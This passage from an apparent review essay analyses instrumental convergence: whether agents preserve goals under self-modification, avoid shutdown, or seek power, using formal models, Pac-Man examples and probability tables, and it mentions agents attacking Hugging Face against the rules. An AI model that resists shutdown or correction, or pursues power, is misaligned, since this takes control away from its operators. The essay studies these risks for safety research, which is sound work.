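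However, the agent can accept only changes whose harm is remote, improbable or slight. If it were certain to become useless at the next step, it would lose 9, which is 900 times the error it tolerates. An agent with errors of knowledge therefore still preserves its goals, at least for the kinds of error Tětek and colleagues study. One that chooses imperfectly still resists changes that would cause sudden and obvious harm, but it has no guarantee that its goals will last.

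The theorem is about how well the agent performs by its original goal, which isn't quite the same as whether it keeps that goal. An agent whose policy does nothing after step 66 might want something else, or it might still have the same goal but no longer be able to act on it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Tětek and colleagues say that not every agent of this kind will do as badly as the bound allows. They studied the worst case to learn what designers could guarantee. How often agents would deteriorate depends on how they make their mistakes. If an agent picked at random from all the policies within .01 of the best, it might well deteriorate, because almost nothing restricts what those policies do after step 66, and there are usually more ways to do a task badly than to do it well. An agent that had to write each new policy itself would more likely keep the one it had.

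The model also lets the agent make any change to itself at any time. Agents with less freedom do at least as well as the bound and may do much better. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent in a complicated world could still gradually gain nearly unlimited control over itself, even if it couldn't edit its own code, for example by influencing its operators or the design of its successors. This is plausible for a very capable agent, but a weaker one may never find a way to do it.

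In one respect the model overestimates how well the agent preserves its goals. The limit of .01 covers everything that all the agent's successors will ever do, so its first choice must be nearly right about the whole chain. An agent that judged each change as though it were the last could drift further. Suppose that at every step it installs a successor that earns .001 less per step than it does. Each change on its own reduces the total by .009, which is within the limit, but together the changes reduce it by .09, measured from the start. After a thousand changes the agent earns nothing.

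This model assumes that nobody outside the agent can correct it. If operators restored the original policy every 20 steps, and the agent let them, the agent's expected loss would stay below .08 by the same formula. But a successor with different goals might not let them restore it.

The result depends most on discounting. If designers really care a hundred times less about something 44 steps away, the agent serves them almost perfectly, because the collapse at step 67 matters to them no more than a loss of .01 today. The deterioration is a problem only if they care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor for some other reason, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation. With no discounting and a fixed lifetime, later losses would count in full, so an agent that starts within .01 of the best could never expect to lose more than .01 later. Tětek and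 colleagues suggest studying this case.

Errors of knowledge are also more harmful than the table suggests, because the model includes only some of them. Its agents with wrong beliefs are wrong about the world, but they know exactly what each change to themselves would do, which real agents often won't know. Everitt and colleagues describe an ignorant agent that lacks this knowledge and may ruin itself even if its utilities and its reasoning about the rest of the world are free of error. They leave learning about the effects of self-modification to later work. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew how inaccurate its choices were would be more reluctant to change itself.

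### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a perfectly rational agent would try to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that such an agent has to. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, so they need to show that an agent that gives up its goal fails to take some means the goal requires.

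In one example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. Suppose she paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day the wall stays unfinished, but she no longer wants it to be blue. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time.

The natural reply is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and doesn't press the button. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you no longer have the goal by the time the failure occurs.

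Replying to Southan's post about the paper on the web forum LessWrong, one critic argued that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not failure follows. This seems right. If Marian had refused to buy enough paint for the second day, she would have been irrational when she refused, before anything had gone wrong. The same reasoning applies to the button, which is just as necessary as the paint.

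Southan suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then. Whether such an agent keeps its goal depends on how it counts successes and failures. Suppose that if Marian presses the button, she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall. If she only wants to avoid failing at goals she still has, she does better by giving up the goal, because then she can't fail. If she wants to succeed at goals she still has, she does better by keeping it. If she wants the wall to be blue, whether or not she still has that goal tomorrow, she should press the button. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense reasons in this last way.

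Another commenter thought that the argument described Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents. Southan disagreed, because he wasn't predicting that agents would change their goals, only denying that changing them would be irrational. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. His argument therefore doesn't dispute Bostrom's claim that goal preservation is useful, but it challenges the inference that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Gallow, by contrast, finds that instrumental rationality gives agents a bias towards preserving their desires.

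Several commenters thought the argument worked only for an extremely short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent has two ways to make ten paperclips, one of which would also turn its goal into making cakes. It has no reason to prefer either if it counts only the paperclips it makes now, but it should keep its goal if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Foresight does matter for limited agents, though. One commenter noted that planning two steps ahead could be enough to give an agent a reason to keep its goal, and doubted that an agent with less foresight could change its goals at all. Such an agent might still change them by accident.

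An agent may also preserve its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. One commenter compared AI systems to Gandhi, who would have refused a change that made him willing to murder, and argued that people are likely to build systems that care about their goals in the same way. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a prediction about what people are likely to build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents unlike any that exist today.

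## How widely convergence holds across the goals agents might have

An agent could have any of infinitely many goals, so a claim about "most goals" has no definite meaning until we decide how to count them. Turner and colleagues compared the permutations of each reward function. Philosophers have since sampled utilities from probability distributions, and other researchers count only goals an agent could have learnt in training. Two reasonable ways of counting can give different answers about the same decision.

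### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants. Each possible outcome has a utility, which measures how well it would satisfy her desires, and she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow draws each outcome's utility at random and independently of the others, from distributions that are symmetric around the same expected value.

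Sia's desires can also concern how an outcome comes about. For example, she might prefer to keep calculating digits of π rather than stop to take over a power station. For most of the argument, therefore, no two acts lead to exactly the same outcome.

When Sia has only two options and no later choices, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to survive and the other is to shut down. The difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, because it depends on independent numbers that are each as likely to be high as low. Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to Sia protecting her life, or improving her reasoning, technology or resources. Some desires make these means a waste of time. For example, if all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay her.

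However, Gallow does find three biases. One appears when Sia has at least three options and the numbers all come from the same normal distribution. The less an act leaves to chance, the more likely she is to choose it. If an act has many possible results, its expected utility averages many random numbers, so high and low numbers tend to cancel out and the act seldom comes top. The standard deviation of its expected utility is proportional to

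√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible results. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, .5 for one with four equally likely results and .1 for one with a hundred.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would make her choose the first. Changing them leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. She is therefore more than 50 per cent likely to keep them, and the probability is 2/3 if the utilities all come from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires her to keep them, but Gallow assumes she judges the future by her present desires. He expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, though not all.

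Finally, Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose that on each of five days she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the prizes' utilities come from the same distribution, the first prize is her favourite with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. The small Pac-Man game works the same way, and here Gallow's model gives the same answer as counting permutations. Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3 if he can choose his fruit and 1/2 if a coin toss determines it.

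But a bias towards having choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing offers more choices, so she tends to play. In a version with at most two rounds, where each possible ending has its own normally distributed utility, she plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. This result depends on her caring about how she survives. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would play half the time.

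Two of these biases can work against each other in an agent that is bad at predicting. Suppose Sia knows exactly what will happen if she accepts shutdown, and has two plans for avoiding it, each with several equally likely outcomes. The table applies Gallow's model to this choice.

| Possible results of each plan for staying on | Chance that Sia accepts shutdown | Chance that she stays on |
|---|---|---|
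| 1 | .333 | .667 |
| 2 | .366 | .634 |
| 4 | .398 | .602 |
| 100 | .478 | .522 |

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and follow one of two plans. If it can foresee everything, it is twice as likely to stay on as to shut down. As the plans become less predictable, this bias almost disappears. An agent with little foresight may therefore be less biased towards survival than one with perfect foresight, even if their desires come from the same distribution.

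Gallow also warns against confusing a bias with a high probability. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that random desires lead to biases, not guarantees, and treats the size of the biases as an open question.

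### Ranking options by power

Tarsney makes a more favourable case in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agents move through a decision tree of choices, chance events and final outcomes. A strategy specifies what to do at each choice, and so determines a lottery over the final outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power at points in the tree from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

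Like Gallow, Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random, but they don't have to be independent. Besides treating all permutations of a utility function as equally likely, he assumes that every region of possible utility functions has some probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He then considers an agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one, and distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

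- Weak convergence means that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- Strict convergence means that it is more likely to choose it.
- Absolute convergence means that it chooses it with probability 1.

Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. How strong the convergence is depends on what "more powerful" means.

| What makes a position more powerful | Strongest convergence that Tarsney proves |
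|---|---|
| It offers all the lotteries of the other position, and more | Strict |
| It extends the other position's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

Money, energy and computing power are examples of the second kind of advantage, at least in an idealised case. If extra energy makes an agent more likely to succeed at anything it tries, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others has a use for it and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

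Tarsney thinks survival is usually an advantage of this kind too. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so its destruction leads to only one lottery. If it survives, it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

This is the best reply to Gallow on survival. The two arguments differ on whether being dead and being alive but inactive can count as the same outcome. The table shows how much this matters if the utilities of different outcomes are drawn independently from one continuous distribution and the agent breaks ties by coin toss.

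| How one describes the choice | Chance that the agent survives |
|---|---|
| Survival leads to one outcome, different from death | 1/2 |
| Survival lets the agent choose between two outcomes, both different from death | 2/3 |
| Survival lets the agent choose between two outcomes, one of them equivalent to death | 3/4 |

Tarsney's description seems right for goals that concern only the outside world. An agent that cares only that malaria is cured has no reason to prefer being dead to being idle. Gallow's description suits an agent that also cares about its own actions, or one whose presence makes a difference even when it is idle, perhaps because it uses electricity or worries its operators.

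The options in most real choices are harder to rank, because each rules out something that another allows. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Pac-Man's three outcomes can illustrate the proof. Suppose one position lets him rule out any one outcome and leaves equal chances of the other two. A second position lets him give any one outcome a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

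If an agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 10 and 0, the first position is worth 10 to it and the second is worth 8. If they are 10, 0 and 0, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 6. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please mostly wants a better chance of the best. If the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents choose the first position. But if goals that make nearly everything worthless are much more common, most agents choose the second. Not knowing an agent's goals gives us no reason to use one distribution rather than the other.

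Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents converge on power has some truth, but may predict little when their options can't be ranked. Near-absolute power would be an exception. When many agents have similar strength, though, seeking power is risky and may require giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

He also points out that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured by even odds, but Gallow's even odds apply to a choice between two acts. With ten acts, his model guarantees only that each has a probability of at least 1/512, though the true figure could be much higher.

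### From useful means to catastrophic ones

Bostrom claims that certain means are useful for many goals, which Thorstad calls "goal realization". Thorstad uses "goal pursuit" for the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those means. He adds a stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

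*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on exactly what the goal is. In Gallow's example of fetching milk, buying a van might make the milk more likely to arrive at all, but less likely to arrive within ten minutes.

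Goal pursuit is harder to establish because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Catastrophic goal pursuit is even harder to establish. For example, most people want to be paid for their work, but few would commit serious crimes for money, and hardly any want to rule the world.

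Misalignment alone doesn't make an AI system dangerous, because its goals could be wrong by very little. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Thorstad thinks the argument needs agents that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or that value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

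He doubts that capable systems will be so badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that language models don't always read instructions in the most literal way, but one answer to an imaginary case is weak evidence about what an agent would do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, which is evidence that agents can pursue a goal even when they know they are breaking the rules, but not that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

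Thorstad also objects that the theorem about optimal policies mainly concerns shutdown, while the disputed claim is about disempowering humanity. An agent that only wants to save the whales may also avoid shutdown. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals might be good for people.

A partial answer to this objection is that people lose some control over an agent that stops them from switching it off, even if it means well. But how much control they lose depends on what the agent has to do to stop them, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

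Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with whatever any of the others suggests. Each can get any pizza they like, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, they have to compete for power, at least to some extent. Whether an agent's pursuit of its goals leads to catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how far those goals conflict with what people want.

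### Goals that training produces

Developers know something about the goals they train into a system, so drawing utilities at random overstates their ignorance. Krakovna and Kramar account for this by counting only the goals compatible with an agent's training.

Suppose Pac-Man's trainers reward him for choosing the cherry over the apple in mazes without ghosts. Three of the six variants of his utility function fit this training, and he survives under two of those three. The proportion is still two-thirds because the training changed how he values the fruit but not how he values the ghost.

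If the trainers also teach him to prefer the ghost, which stands for shutdown, to either fruit, he will accept shutdown whenever he faces the same three outcomes. But a new maze might contain five kinds of fruit that he has never seen, and he may like one of them more than the ghost. If the utilities of all eight outcomes were originally independent draws from one distribution, he avoids shutdown in the new maze with probability 5/8. With 97 new kinds of fruit, the probability is .97.

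This simple example shows why many of the goals that fit an agent's training can lead it to avoid shutdown. The result depends heavily on the assumption that training on familiar fruit gives no information about the value of new fruit. If Pac-Man judged each new fruit by how similar it is to cherries and apples, he would probably still prefer shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that agents sometimes generalise badly. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learnt to open chests with keys was put in places with plenty of keys, where it collected the keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become less common as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. This is plausible for mistakes that training can expose, but less reassuring about how an agent will respond to opportunities for power that its developers can't safely include in training.

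The keys also suggest another way convergence could arise. They were originally useful only for opening chests, but the agent came to pursue them even when it had no use for more. If training often rewards agents for gaining money or access, the agents may start to value these things for their own sake. They would then seek money or access without having to work out whether it helps, so convergence of this kind requires little skill at planning.

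Ngo raised a more basic doubt in his exchange with Turner, arguing that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learnt and acts on after training, which may be very different in kind from reward functions. If neural networks are good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes, as they might be, then agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without developing the usual instrumental goals.

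Turner agreed that this was important but considered it a separate issue from whether agents choose optimally. He thought the theorems could still help predict what a superintelligent agent wouldn't do if it ended up with the goal specified by its reward function. If it ended up with a different goal, researchers would also have to consider which goals training tends to produce. This is a reasonable limit on the theorems, but it doesn't answer Ngo's doubt about whether agents would end up with the goals their reward functions specify.

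Some of the goals that agents learn may concern power itself. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Suppose half of all agents have an aversion or attraction to survival that is strong enough to decide what they do, and the other half choose survival with probability 2/3. If the two attitudes are equally common, the overall chance that an agent chooses survival is about .58. If training turns every such attitude into an aversion, the chance falls to 1/3.

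*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that accounts of convergence tend to assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values helps an intelligent system adapt, and isn't a flaw that a superintelligence would remove. Power is still useful to an agent with many values, since money, for example, can serve several of them. But the agent may not be willing to give up much else to get power.

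### What an agent does when it doesn't deliberate

The Pac-Man who often went left out of habit usually died, although most of his possible goals favoured survival. Doing nothing can have the same effect when an agent has no time to deliberate. Suppose an agent deliberates half the time and then chooses survival with probability 2/3, averaged over the goals it might have. Otherwise it does nothing and accepts shutdown. Its overall chance of survival is

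1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3.

Even if the bias were so strong that the agent chose survival every time it deliberated, it would survive only half the time. With the original bias, survival would be more likely than shutdown only if the agent deliberated more than three-quarters of the time.

A different default can have the opposite effect. If the agent deliberates with probability d, and its default behaviour keeps it running with probability s, its chance of survival is 2d/3 + (1 − d)s. The table gives the results when d is 1/2.

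| What the agent does when it doesn't deliberate | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Always accepts shutdown | .333 |
| Stays on half the time | .583 |
| Stays on two-thirds of the time | .667 |
| Always stays on | .833 |

A default reinforces the bias if it keeps the agent running more often than deliberation would, which here means more than two-thirds of the time. A habit of continuing until a task is finished, or of working around interruptions, could do this even if the agent doesn't understand why staying on is useful.

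Doing nothing can also keep an agent running if the shutdown procedure waits for the agent to save its work and confirm that it is ready. If operators can simply cut the power, a passive agent shuts down.

Passivity also serves some of the usual instrumental goals better than others. An agent that does nothing will normally keep its goals unless somebody changes them, but it won't acquire resources. Having too little time to deliberate could therefore make an agent less likely to seek resources but no less likely to preserve its goals.

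How often an agent deliberates may also depend on the decision. An agent that learns an hour beforehand that its operators plan to switch it off has time to work out whether it would rather stay on. If they switch it off without warning, it has no chance to act on its goals.
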